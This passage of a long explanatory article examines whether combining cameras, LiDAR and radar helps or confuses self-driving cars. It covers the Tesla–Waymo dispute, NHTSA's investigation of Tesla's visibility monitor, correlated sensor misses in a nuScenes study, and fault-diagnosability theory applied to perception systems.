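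Relying on cameras alone also limits how engineers can monitor the car. They can check each camera's data separately, or compare cameras that are all vulnerable to glare and darkness. Elluswamy says that engineers can attach probes to Tesla's network to study, for example, the 3D scene it has inferred. Producing all of this output takes too long in a moving car, so much of it is for training and debugging. A probe also shows what the network has inferred, which may be wrong.

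### The separate argument about cost

Musk has also long objected to the price of LiDAR. Mathews (2025), in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*, quotes his 2019 description of LiDARs as "expensive sensors that are unnecessary". Elluswamy likewise presents Tesla's cars as a "low-cost scalable solution to transport".

Low cost could improve safety. If a camera-only system were somewhat safer than human drivers and many more people could afford it, it might prevent more crashes in total than a safer system that few people use. A larger fleet also records more rare events for training. But these benefits would exist even if sensors never conflicted, and they aren't evidence that adding a radar makes a particular car less safe.

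The price difference may not last. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla's camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) covers a talk by Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo. Dolgov said Waymo was on its sixth generation of hardware and that each generation had cut the cost drastically. Electrek has heard that Waymo will soon pay around $60,000 for a complete vehicle, including sensors, and puts Tesla's cost advantage at about $20,000. It doesn't give a source for either figure.

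### Waymo's reply

For nearly two decades, engineers agreed that a self-driving car needed several kinds of sensor so that each could make up for the others' weaknesses, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, still takes this view.

Dolgov accepts part of Tesla's case. Because humans can drive with their eyes alone, cameras are a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product, or for a car meant only to match human performance. CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* also quotes him as saying that more sensors increase both complexity and performance. But he argues that "weak sensing" makes progress level off too early for a driverless car meant to be far safer than a human driver. Each extra "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes roughly ten times as much effort as the last, so fast early progress with cameras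 doesn't show that they will eventually be good enough.

In the same talk, reported in August 2026, Dolgov said that cameras, LiDAR and radar are "not backups to each other". Simple voting would therefore be a poor answer to Musk's question, because it treats the sensors as interchangeable. Only the camera can detect whether a traffic light is red. In thick fog, the radar might be the only sensor to detect the car ahead, and the other two would outvote it.

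Waymo's software uses an encoder for each kind of sensor to turn the raw data into numerical features, then merges the features into a single view of the scene. Dolgov told the podcast Cheeky Pint that a decoder then works out how to drive. The software merges the features before reducing any one sensor's data to an answer like "car" or "empty road", so it doesn't tally separate answers from the sensors. Training determines how much influence each sensor has, and this can vary with the conditions.

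Such a network still has a rule for handling conflicts between sensors, but the rule is implicit in what it has learned and may be a bad one. For example, researchers tested camera-radar fusion algorithms on nuScenes and found that they relied so heavily on the camera that blurred images hurt performance far more than false or missing radar points did.

Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur whom Electrek quotes, replies to Musk that every sensor has a margin of error and that fusion reduces it. The standard way to combine two measurements *x₁* and *x₂* gives more weight to the one with the smaller uncertainty *σ*:

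estimate = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

If a camera puts a car 20 metres away with an uncertainty of 2 metres, and a radar puts it 18 metres away with an uncertainty of 1 metre, the combined estimate is 18.4 metres. The combined uncertainty is about 0.9 metres, lower than either sensor's alone.

This works when both sensors measure the same object and their errors are independent. It doesn't help in the example of the car 8 metres ahead, where the camera's line of sight through the reported car meets the road 16 metres away. Averaging 8 and 16 with equal weights gives 12 metres, which is wrong whichever sensor is right. Husain's reply is correct about ordinary measurement noise, but Musk's question is about cases where one sensor is wrong.

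Despite Dolgov's remark, Waymo's sensors do sometimes stand in for one another. Dolgov showed a car that used its other sensors to drive back to the depot after catching a tree branch its wipers couldn't remove. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the combined view "redundant" and lists the sensors' complementary strengths as another benefit.

A discrepancy monitor depends on redundancy between sensors, because it can compare only what two sensors both measure, such as whether something solid is blocking the lane. In a system like Waymo's, the monitor would also need a separate output from each encoder.

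Waymo describes one independent monitor on its cars, but it checks the driving plan rather than perception. This "validation layer" tests every path from the main software against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block any that risks a collision. Waymo doesn't say whether the layer has its own perception. If it relied on the main software's perception, it could approve a path through a pedestrian whom the software had missed.

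Some of Waymo's evidence comes from individual cases. Dolgov showed people climbing over a concrete barrier onto a road at night, and children chasing dogs across an unlit street, all clear to the LiDAR and almost invisible to the camera. In 2025, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard engineering, showed the LiDAR detecting people about to step into the road before the cameras did. These cases show that a second kind of sensor can help, but Waymo chose them and would have little reason to show a LiDAR error confusing the car.

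Waymo's overall record is stronger evidence. According to the company's figures, its cars had 94% fewer serious-injury crashes over 220 million miles with no human driver than human drivers would have had. This makes it hard to argue that sensor contention prevents a car with several sensors from being safe. But it doesn't show how safe the same car would be with cameras alone, and Thirumalai told Mathews that Waymo's system can't be compared statistically with other companies' systems because there is a lack of comparable safety metrics.

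Tesla's figures don't show whether extra sensors add confusion either. Elluswamy says that cars using Full Self-Driving (FSD) travel at least twice as far between collisions as manually driven cars. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sensors, and FSD in customers' cars has a human supervisor who can prevent crashes.

### Highways and heavy rain

Musk's post also falsely claimed that contention is why "Waymos can't drive on highways". According to Electrek, Waymo had by then been testing driverless cars on freeways in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles for years, with employees as passengers. Tesla's robotaxis, which use only cameras, didn't drive on freeways without an employee supervising, so keeping robotaxis off freeways wasn't evidence of a problem with combining sensors.

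Musk added that LiDAR works poorly in snow, rain and dust because they scatter its light, and that this is why Waymo's cars stop working in any heavy precipitation. These conditions do scatter LiDAR's light, but his conclusion about Waymo is too strong. Electrek countered with a video of a Waymo car driving itself in heavy rain and pointed out that, under Tesla's own terms, its robotaxi service may be limited in bad weather. Dolgov showed an example from a dust storm in which the LiDAR clearly detected a pedestrian while the camera recorded almost nothing.

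### The investigation of Tesla's camera monitor

A camera-only car has no other kind of sensor to show when its cameras can no longer see the road, so Tesla's cars rely on their degradation detection system to identify this from the images. NHTSA is investigating whether that system is defective.

NHTSA opened its preliminary investigation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four reported crashes. It later identified nine, including the fatal one. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from about 2.4 million. If NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla doesn't issue a recall, a panel would consider whether to force one, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*.

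The alleged defect is that the monitor fails to detect poor visibility and warn the driver properly. The evidence includes the nine crashes and additional ones from Tesla's responses. In the additional crashes, warnings were late or absent, and FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA believes limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting, so there may be others. It also plans to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

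The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars. It might not have prevented them, since an earlier warning helps only if the driver has time to react. NHTSA has concerns about the monitor both before and after the update.

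In its July 2026 information request, NHTSA asks Tesla which reduced-visibility conditions the system cannot recognize. The driver would get no warning in those conditions, no matter how sensitive the monitor's threshold is. The agency also asks how far away the system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how often its alerts are correct or false.

NHTSA also asks how Tesla balances missed warnings against false ones. It wants to know why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more. The question about braking suggests that a car can brake for things that aren't there even without conflicting radar data.

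The request that has attracted the most attention concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla gave it to NHTSA earlier in the investigation, and the agency now wants the related messages, test records and safety assessments. NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the document almost certainly shows radar catching situations that cameras miss, but acknowledges that the document's contents are unknown. The title would fit that guess, an account of a single incident or one engineer's opinion.

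The nine crashes show that a camera-based monitor can fail in fairly common conditions. They are much weaker evidence that Tesla should have kept radar. FSD is a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision, so these crashes also involved drivers who didn't intervene in time. There is no comparison group of similar cars with radar driving in the same glare and dust, and NHTSA has not found that radar would have prevented any of the crashes. Radar might well have detected a vehicle ahead through dust, but this would have helped only if the software had acted on it, and some fusion algorithms discard radar echoes that match nothing in the camera image.

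Two of NHTSA's other requests could produce better evidence. NHTSA asked for Tesla's tests in reduced visibility from before and after the 2021 switch to cameras, along with any comparisons between versions or configurations. Tests of the same car with and without radar would provide direct evidence about Musk's claim. NHTSA also asked whether photon counting would have improved detection in each crash. If it would have revealed the vehicle ahead, that would support Elluswamy's view that the cameras can capture enough information.

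Tesla's answers to these two requests, and to the one about "Radar Saves Us", were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for these and five other requests to 23 September. As of early December, NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall or closed the case.

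## How often cameras and LiDAR fail together

A discrepancy monitor raises no alarm when both sensors are wrong in the same way. If fog hides a stopped car from the camera and the LiDAR, both show an empty road and the monitor finds no conflict. The monitor's value therefore depends on how often the sensors' errors coincide.

Two sensors' errors are independent if a failure in one makes a failure in the other neither more nor less likely. Suppose the camera misses an object with probability *p₁* and the LiDAR misses it with probability *p₂*. If their errors are independent, both miss it with probability *p₁p₂*. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a formula that also covers linked errors:

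P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors. It is 0 for independent errors. For two sensors with the same miss rate, it is 1 if they always miss the same objects.

In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several sensors fail at the same time. Fog, for example, can make both a camera and a LiDAR miss cars without damaging either sensor. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of cars in clear weather and 20% in fog, 5% of driving is in fog, and the sensors' errors are independent within each kind of weather. Each sensor then misses 1.95% of cars overall. Multiplying the two overall rates gives an estimate of 38 cars in 100,000 missed by both sensors, but the actual number is about 210, nearly all of them in fog.

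Two sensors can miss the same object more easily than they can report the same ghost, because a shared miss only requires both to report nothing, while their false detections have to be in roughly the same place to match.

### Two detectors on the same scenes

Cao, Jaber and colleagues measured how often a camera and a LiDAR find the same objects in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (October 2026). They ran a camera-only detector, StreamPETR, and a LiDAR-only detector, TransFusion-L, on the same recordings and compared the results with human labels. A detection counted only if its confidence was at least 0.3 and, viewed from above, its box and the labelled box overlapped by more than 30% of the area they covered together.

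The study covers about 0.4 million labelled objects: 187,544 from nuScenes, about 191,000 from Waymo's public driving data and about 19,000 from KITTI. The cars that recorded them had different equipment. The nuScenes cars had one 32-beam LiDAR and six cameras, Waymo's had five of each, and the KITTI recordings have a 64-beam LiDAR but only a front camera view. The full breakdown is for nuScenes:

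| Objects | Both found it | Neither | Camera only | LiDAR only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8% | 31.2% | 8.6% | 22.4% |
| 0–10 m | 70.9% | 5.2% | 10.4% | 13.5% |
| 10–30 m | 46.2% | 19.7% | 11.3% | 22.8% |
| 30–50 m | 30.2% | 35.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% |
| Beyond 50 m | 19.1% | 58.3% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| Cars | 52.1% | 23.0% | 5.3% | 19.6% |
| Trucks | 46.5% | 26.4% | 2.9% | 24.2% |
| Pedestrians | 28.4% | 37.1% | 13.7% | 20.8% |
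| Bicycles | 21.3% | 46.0% | 14.2% | 18.5% |
| Traffic cones | 30.2% | 38.7% | 16.8% | 14.3% |

The detectors disagreed on 31.0% of all objects. With about 31 labelled objects per frame, that is nearly ten disagreements per frame in ordinary driving, with no attack or broken sensor. Even within 10 metres, they disagreed on 23.9% of objects. A monitor therefore can't usefully treat every mismatch as an emergency and needs other evidence to decide which ones matter.

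Some disagreements between the sensors are predictable from an object's size and its direction from the car. Only the camera found 16.8% of traffic cones, compared with 2.9% of trucks, because a small object returns few laser points. The pattern was similar in KITTI and Waymo's data, where only the camera found 11.2% and 14.8% of pedestrians, compared with 3.8% and 5.1% of cars. On nuScenes, the LiDAR detector found a larger share of objects than the camera detector, by 7 percentage points in front of the car and 20 points behind it. Cao and colleagues suggest that the gap is larger behind the car because the rear camera has a wider lens.

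### Are the misses independent?

The study doesn't test whether the detectors' misses are independent, but its percentages show that the detectors tended to miss the same objects. The camera detector missed 53.6% of objects (the 22.4% that only the LiDAR detector found plus the 31.2% that neither found), and the LiDAR detector missed 39.8%. If the misses were independent, both detectors would have missed 21.3% of objects (0.536 × 0.398). Both missed 31.2%, which gives a correlation of about 0.40 between their misses.

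Combining near and far objects could create this correlation, just as combining clear weather and fog did in the earlier example. If so, it should disappear among objects at similar distances:

| Distance | Camera missed | LiDAR missed | Both, if independent | Both, observed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% | 0.29 |
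| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% | 0.36 |
| Beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 0.51 |

The correlation is weaker at close range, but the share of nearby objects missed by both detectors was still nearly twice what independence predicts. The published percentages imply that roughly 8%, 42%, 29% and 21% of the objects were in the four distance bands, from nearest to farthest. If failures were independent within each band, both detectors would miss about 23.6% of all objects. Distance therefore explains only about a quarter of the gap between the 21.3% predicted by overall independence and the 31.2% observed, although it may explain somewhat more because it also varies within each band.

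Object type doesn't explain the gap either. If the detectors failed independently, 12.1% of cars would be missed by both, but the actual figure was 23.0%. For pedestrians, the expected figure was 29.4% and the actual figure was 37.1%.

Agreement between the detectors is therefore weak evidence that the road is clear. If their errors were rare and independent, they would disagree about nearly every object that at least one of them missed. On nuScenes, they disagreed about only half of these objects. With independent errors and the same miss rates, they would have disagreed about roughly 70%. The rest of the shortfall comes from their high miss rates.

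Agreement between the two sensors is also stronger evidence in some places than in others. At least one detector found about 95% of objects within 10 metres, but only about 42% of those beyond 50 metres. A monitor could use these rates to mark areas where the road may not be empty even if both sensors report that it is. Cao and colleagues built a map that estimates each detector's chance of finding an object at a given place from the distance, the direction and the density of laser points. They used it to improve fusion, but a monitor could use it too. However, the map gives a separate estimate for each sensor, so multiplying the two chances of a miss would again assume that the sensors fail independently.

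### What the percentages leave out

These miss rates are probably much higher than a production car's. StreamPETR and TransFusion-L are research detectors, and the study scored each frame separately, while a car can keep tracking an object that its detectors briefly miss. Cao and colleagues also tried weaker camera detectors. As the detectors improved, the share of objects that both found rose and the share that neither found fell.

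Some recorded misses are really position errors. A box for a pedestrian half a metre deep fails the overlap test if it is more than about 27 centimetres too far away, whereas a box for a car 4.5 metres long can be off by up to 2.4 metres. A camera can easily misjudge the distance to a pedestrian by 27 centimetres, and a driving system might still brake in time despite that error. Results beyond 50 metres are also hard to interpret because the detectors' joint range ends at about that distance.

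Other gaps in the study could mean that the percentages understate the problem. The study counts only labelled objects, so it can't show how often both detectors miss something that nobody labelled. It didn't separate the results by weather or light, because those vary by scene and can't explain why a detector finds one pedestrian in a frame and misses another. It also didn't count ghost objects, which would add disagreements and perhaps some false agreements.

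### Why both sensors miss the same object

Cameras and LiDAR both capture less detail on distant objects. In a camera with a focal length of 720 pixels, a pedestrian half a metre wide and 50 metres away is about 7 pixels wide. If a LiDAR's beams are 1.3 degrees apart vertically, they are 1.1 metres apart at that distance, so only one or two beams hit the person at any point across their width. On nuScenes, when an object was more than 50 metres away and returned fewer than five laser points, the camera and LiDAR detectors both missed it 91% of the time.

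Another vehicle can hide an object from both the camera and the LiDAR, especially if the two sensors are close together. Mounting them farther apart gives one a chance to detect an object hidden from the other, but also causes more disagreements in which neither sensor has failed.

It is harder to judge how often bad weather makes both sensors fail together. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which presents a safety model from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, argues that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and LiDAR but cause different mistakes. The camera might miss a real object, while the LiDAR might report one that isn't there because particles in the air reflect its pulses. The sensors would then disagree, and a monitor could raise an alarm. This argument is reasonable for light reflecting off nearby droplets, but fog also weakens the echoes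 from real objects behind it, so a distant car can disappear from both the camera image and the LiDAR point cloud.

Sensors can also share hardware. If a camera and a LiDAR sit on the same roof bracket and a knock turns it by 1 degree, they stay aligned with each other but not with the car. Both would then place an object 50 metres ahead almost 0.9 metres too far to one side, and comparing them would not reveal the error. A shared power failure is easier to notice because both sensors stop sending data. Heat can affect several sensors at once, and Possenti and colleagues cite studies of heat-induced calibration drift in both LiDARs and radars. To their knowledge, nobody had systematically catalogued how different sensor faults interact. An attacker can also cause a joint failure by deliberately deceiving both sensors at once.

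Training can lead the camera and LiDAR detectors to make the same errors even when the sensors share no physical cause of failure. If people label the training data with a fixed list of classes that excludes deer, neither detector learns to report deer. Separate networks can also make similar errors on difficult examples.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between errors in pairs of neural networks that classified small images. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation was about 0.71 for handwritten letters and 0.74 for photographs of animals and machines. Training them on separate images lowered the correlations to about 0.58 and 0.66. Changing one network's design or its random starting values made almost no difference.

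They then penalized the networks for making the same mistakes. This could push the error correlation for letters below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. Giving each network a different view of a 3D digit, as a rough stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but the errors were still too strongly linked for the system to gain the full benefit of independence. The researchers say the results from these toy tasks don't carry over directly to cameras, LiDAR and radar. The results do show that separately built networks can have strongly linked errors.

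### What radar adds

Fog and rain affect radar much less than they affect cameras and LiDAR, and radar's typical mistakes also have different causes. For example, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* points out that irrelevant metal objects can mislead radar but are unlikely to affect a camera.

A sensor with unrelated errors can be more useful than a more accurate one with linked errors. In the fog example, the camera and the LiDAR both missed about 210 cars in 100,000. Suppose the engineers add a radar that misses 10% of cars in any weather, independently of the other sensors. The number of cars that all three sensors miss would then fall to about 21. If they instead added a second LiDAR with the same miss rates as the first, the number would fall only to about 40, even though the LiDAR misses just 1.95% of cars overall. The figure of 40 is probably too low, because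 it assumes that the two LiDARs' errors are independent within each kind of weather.

Radar still shares some causes of failure with the other sensors. It returns fewer points from distant objects, and its hardware can overheat. Its errors would also create more disagreements between sensors to resolve.

Possenti and colleagues found comparatively little research on radar's own faults, and they describe one diagnostic method that uses radar only as a fault-free reference for the other sensors. Cao and colleagues leave radar to future work, so their study can't show how often radar would have found an object that both detectors missed.

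### Safety claims that multiply failure rates

Companies have a strong reason to want independent sensors, because they greatly reduce the testing needed to demonstrate safety. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) sets a goal of 10 million hours between dangerous sensing failures. It proposes testing a camera subsystem and a separate radar and LiDAR subsystem, each of which has to average only 10,000 hours between failures, instead of testing the whole system to the 10-million-hour standard.

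If the two subsystems fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours, a tenth as often as the goal allows. If the second fails in 1% of the hours in which the first does, both will fail about once in a million hours, which is ten times too often. To meet the goal, the second must fail in no more than 0.1% of the hours in which the first does.

*Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a system with three identical sensors that follows the majority. Each sensor takes a measurement every 0.05 seconds and makes a dangerous error once every 10 million hours on average. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ times per hour. A correlation of 0.00001 between the sensors' errors makes this rate about 7 million times higher, or 3 × 10⁻¹² per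 hour.

Such a small correlation matters because the errors are so rare. For rare errors, ρ is close to the probability that one sensor is wrong when another is. With a correlation of 0.00001, that probability is about 1 in 100,000, compared with about 1 in 720 billion if the errors were independent. The three sensors would still do far better than one, but the system would not be as safe as multiplying their error probabilities suggests.

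Correlation between sensor errors also changes how much testing a company needs. The 2017 study calculates how long each sensor must run without a dangerous error to show, with 95% probability, that the whole system makes fewer than one such error per 10 million hours. Each sensor needs 40 hours if the errors are independent, up to 5,900 hours if the correlation is as high as 0.0001, and 19.2 million hours if the sensors always fail together. These figures come from a simple voting model, and Berk and colleagues expect real fusion software to do better.

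Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018), in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, applied similar reasoning to a system that needs two of three sensors to confirm an object. If the sensors' errors are independent, testing each sensor for about 1,000 hours could replace about 2 billion hours of testing for the whole system. They expect errors in cameras, LiDAR and radar to be only weakly linked because the sensors use different physics, but say this still needs detailed study. They also point out that the third sensor isn't always available. If darkness or dirt disables one sensor for a fifth of the time, the calculation has to use two sensors for that fifth.

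Mobileye's model assumes that the chance of both sensors failing is at most *c* times the product of their failure rates, where *c* is a fixed number. This is a weaker assumption than full independence. The nuScenes results give a *c* of about 1.5 overall and 1.8 within 10 metres, but *c* can't be large when errors are common. For example, if each detector misses half of all objects, they can't both miss more than half, so *c* can't exceed 2. When errors are rare, *c* can be much larger. In the 2017 voting model, a correlation of 0.00001 corresponds to a *c* of about 7 million. The nuScenes results therefore can't support a claim about dangerous errors that happen once in thousands of hours.

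Measuring the correlation directly also takes a lot of data. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 0.001 takes about 4 million independent observations, and consecutive video frames are far from independent. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that directly proving that a car's perception is safe enough would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Using two independent subsystems would reduce this to about 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 would raise it to about 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough to get the full reduction would take roughly as much data as testing the whole system directly.

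A cheaper method estimates error rates by comparing the sensors on ordinary cars, without labels or a more accurate reference sensor. *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2019) showed on simulated data that this works if the statistical model adequately describes how the sensors' errors are related. But if every sensor misses an object, the data look the same as for an empty road. The estimate of how often all the sensors miss the same object therefore depends on the model's assumptions, which are hard to check without knowing what was there.

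*Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) tested the method on real data from five sensors covering the same area, using human labels and a high-resolution LiDAR as the reference. The estimated reliabilities were of the right order of magnitude but not exact, and a safety claim may need more precision. When a correlation is small but much larger than the sensors' failure rates, underestimating it by a factor of ten makes the predicted rate of joint failures about ten times too low.

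## Identifying which sensor is wrong

When two sensors conflict about the same patch of road, at least one is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. This is the difficulty behind Musk's question about which sensor wins. Computer scientists faced the same problem in the 1960s, when they wanted multi-unit computers to find their own faulty parts. They worked out how many components a system needs for cross-checks to trace a fault, and their theory applies to a car's sensors with some changes.

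### Components that test each other

*On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1967) considers a system of units that test one another. In this model, now called the PMC model after the authors' initials, a working unit always reports correctly whether the unit it tests is faulty, but a faulty unit's reports may be right or wrong. An outside program collects all the reports, together called the "syndrome", and must work out from them which units are faulty.

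A diagnostic graph shows each unit as a point and each test as an arrow from the tester to the unit it tests. *Generalized PMC model for the hybrid diagnosis of multiprocessor systems* (2017) defines a consistent fault set as a set of units that could have produced the observed syndrome (the full set of test results) if exactly those units were faulty. Several sets usually fit the same syndrome, so the theory assumes a limit on the number of faults. A system is *t*-diagnosable if the syndrome always identifies all the faulty units when there are at most *t* of them. Its diagnosability is the largest *t* for which this holds.

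Two conditions are necessary:

n ≥ 2t + 1

each unit has at least t testers

Without the first condition, there could be as many faulty units as working ones, and the faulty units could support each other's false reports, so the reports would not show which group was faulty. Without the second, *t* faults could include a unit and all its testers, leaving no reliable report about that unit.

Hakimi and Amin (1974) proved in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* that these conditions are also sufficient if no two units test each other. Comparing two sensors amounts to a mutual test, so we need a stricter rule. *The cyclic diagnosability of Cayley graphs generated by transposition triangle-free unicyclic graphs* (2026) restates a convenient one: we can tell two possible fault sets apart only if some unit outside both sets tests a unit that belongs to just one of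 them.

*A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a classic example in which five units form a ring and each tests the next. Five units would be enough for *t* = 2, but each has only one tester, so the diagnosability is 1. If unit 1 is faulty, its report on unit 2 can't be trusted, and no other unit tests unit 2, so there is no way to tell whether unit 2 is also faulty.

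### Adding a radar to the camera and LiDAR

With only a camera and a LiDAR, *n* is 2. Tracing one fault takes at least three units, so the diagnosability is 0. If the LiDAR reports a car 8 metres ahead and the camera shows an empty road, the camera, the LiDAR or both could be faulty. Better detectors would make such conflicts rarer, but comparing the two sensors still wouldn't show which one was wrong.

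Adding a radar that covers the same patch of road gives three sensors, each tested by the other two, so both conditions hold for *t* = 1. The stricter rule also holds. For example, we can use the radar to distinguish a faulty camera from a faulty LiDAR, because it lies outside both fault sets and tests both sensors.

| Radar reading 8 metres ahead | Comparisons that fail | Fault sets that fit |
|---|---|---|
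| A car | Camera–LiDAR and camera–radar | Camera alone; LiDAR and radar; all three |
| Nothing | Camera–LiDAR and LiDAR–radar | LiDAR alone; camera and radar; all three |

If at most one sensor is faulty, only one fault set is possible in each row. With three sensors, the result is the same as a majority vote. Guaranteeing the right answer with two faulty sensors would require at least five sensors in total, each compared with at least two others.

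Common-cause failures break the assumption of a single fault because they affect several sensors at once. Suppose fog hides a stopped car from the camera and the LiDAR, but the radar detects it. The radar then disagrees with both other sensors, and the smallest set of faults that explains this is a fault in the radar alone, even though the radar is the only sensor that is right. This doesn't contradict the mathematical guarantee, which covers only one fault. Such double failures aren't rare for research detectors, since the camera and LiDAR detectors tested on nuScenes missed the same 31.2% of labelled objects.

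### Where sensors depart from the model

The units in the PMC model all perform the same computation, but a car's sensors measure different things and cover different areas. We therefore have to count *n* separately for each question and each place. Only cameras can detect the colour of a traffic light, so *n* includes only cameras for that question. If a pedestrian is outside the radar's field of view, a car with three sensors has at most two to compare. Antonante and colleagues suggest calculating diagnosability separately for parts of the system, because a car may have enough redundancy to trace faults in obstacle detection but not in traffic-light detection.

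Tests between sensors are also less dependable than the model assumes. Two working sensors can appear to conflict if the image is older than the scan, and a comparison can pass even though one sensor is wrong. Duarte and colleagues note that later versions of the PMC model allow working units to make mistakes in their tests. For perception, Antonante and colleagues describe tests by what their results guarantee:

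| Model of the test | Nothing it covers is faulty | Some of what it covers is faulty | Everything it covers is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Weak-OR | Passes | Fails | Passes or fails |
| Weaker-OR | Passes | Passes or fails | Passes or fails |
| Noisy-OR | Fails with a small probability | Fails with a higher probability | Fails with a higher probability |

When two sensors are compared, Weak-OR matches the PMC model, so two faulty sensors may happen to agree. Weaker-OR is the easiest to achieve in practice, but it removes any guarantee, because a faulty sensor could pass every test and the syndrome would then match a healthy car's.

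### From sensors to modules and outputs

*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) extended the PMC model to perception software. Its example has eleven modules that together estimate the car's position from GPS, a map, LiDAR, motion sensors and cameras. The modules test each other in different ways. For example, the map reader can reject a GPS position that would put the car in a lake.

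The diagnosability *t* is only 1, even though every module has at least two testers. Suppose the module that combines the position estimates is faulty, and so is either the GPS processing or the map matching. Of these three modules, the other eight test only the combining module, so their reports can't show whether the GPS processing or the map matching failed. A designer who does this calculation before building the car can see where another test would help.

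The same research group's 2022 paper, the source of the deer simulation, lists separate failure modes, or ways to fail, for each module and its output. For example, the camera detector may receive an unfamiliar image (a module failure) and therefore miss an obstacle (an output failure). The diagnostic graph connects each test to the failure modes it covers. It also includes known relations, such as the rule that a module has failed if its output is wrong.

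Distinguishing wrong outputs from faulty modules is useful because the car's software has to identify which output to distrust while driving, and engineers have to know which module to fix. Software can also check an output directly by comparing it with another sensor's, but it can rarely check whether a neural network is working properly inside.

A fault early in the software can trigger alarms throughout the later stages. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) addresses this on automated shuttles with a graph of component dependencies. When the researchers injected a sensor failure, the perception modules went straight into an "ignore" state because a component they relied on had failed. The localization modules briefly showed their own error because one of them detected the problem sooner. The ignore state makes the original fault easier to find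 among its consequences.

All of these methods need an accurate graph. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) criticizes the MIT group's earlier monitor for this dependence. If a camera and a LiDAR share a roof bracket but the graph treats them as unrelated, the explanation with the fewest faults for a bent bracket may be that the radar is faulty.

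### Adding checks over time

The diagnostic graph can also cover several moments. The designer stacks copies of the graph, one for each moment, and adds tests that compare them, such as whether an obstacle has disappeared from the detections when it should still be in view.

Antonante and colleagues prove that stacking the graphs from several moments, with tests between them, can't reduce diagnosability. Suppose each moment's graph is enough to identify up to *t* faults, and the whole stack contains at most *t*. Each moment then also contains at most *t*, so we can find every fault by diagnosing the moments separately. Adding tests between moments can only rule out more of the possible fault sets, so a stack is at least as diagnosable as its least diagnosable moment.

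A graph that combines several moments may be much more diagnosable than a graph of a single moment. In the positioning example from 2020, three of the modules run 100 times a second, and their graph has a diagnosability of 1 at each moment. Stacking three moments, which span 0.02 seconds, and adding tests between them raises the diagnosability to 3.

But this increase is smaller than it looks, because the stacked graph counts a module at each moment as a separate unit. A module that stays broken for all three moments counts as three faults, so a diagnosability of 3 covers one lasting fault or three momentary ones. Two modules that stay broken would count as six faults, more than the guarantee covers. Stacking helps most with brief errors, such as a detector that loses a pedestrian for one frame.

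### Three ways to find the faults

Antonante and colleagues developed three methods for inferring failure modes from test results. The deterministic method looks for the smallest set of failures that explains the results. The set must include at least one of the failures covered by each failed test, and a failed module for each wrong output. The method uses the Weaker-OR model, so it ignores tests that pass. For the car 8 metres ahead, with only a camera and a LiDAR, a camera fault and a LiDAR fault are equally small explanations, so the method has no basis for choosing between them.

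The probabilistic method uses a factor graph, which multiplies the probabilities of the individual test results and failures to find the most likely combination. With the Noisy-OR model, each test has a probability *p*ᵈ of detecting a given failure and a probability *p*ᵃ of a false alarm for it. The probability that the test passes is

P(pass) = product of (1 − pᵈ) for each failure present and (1 − pᵃ) for each failure absent

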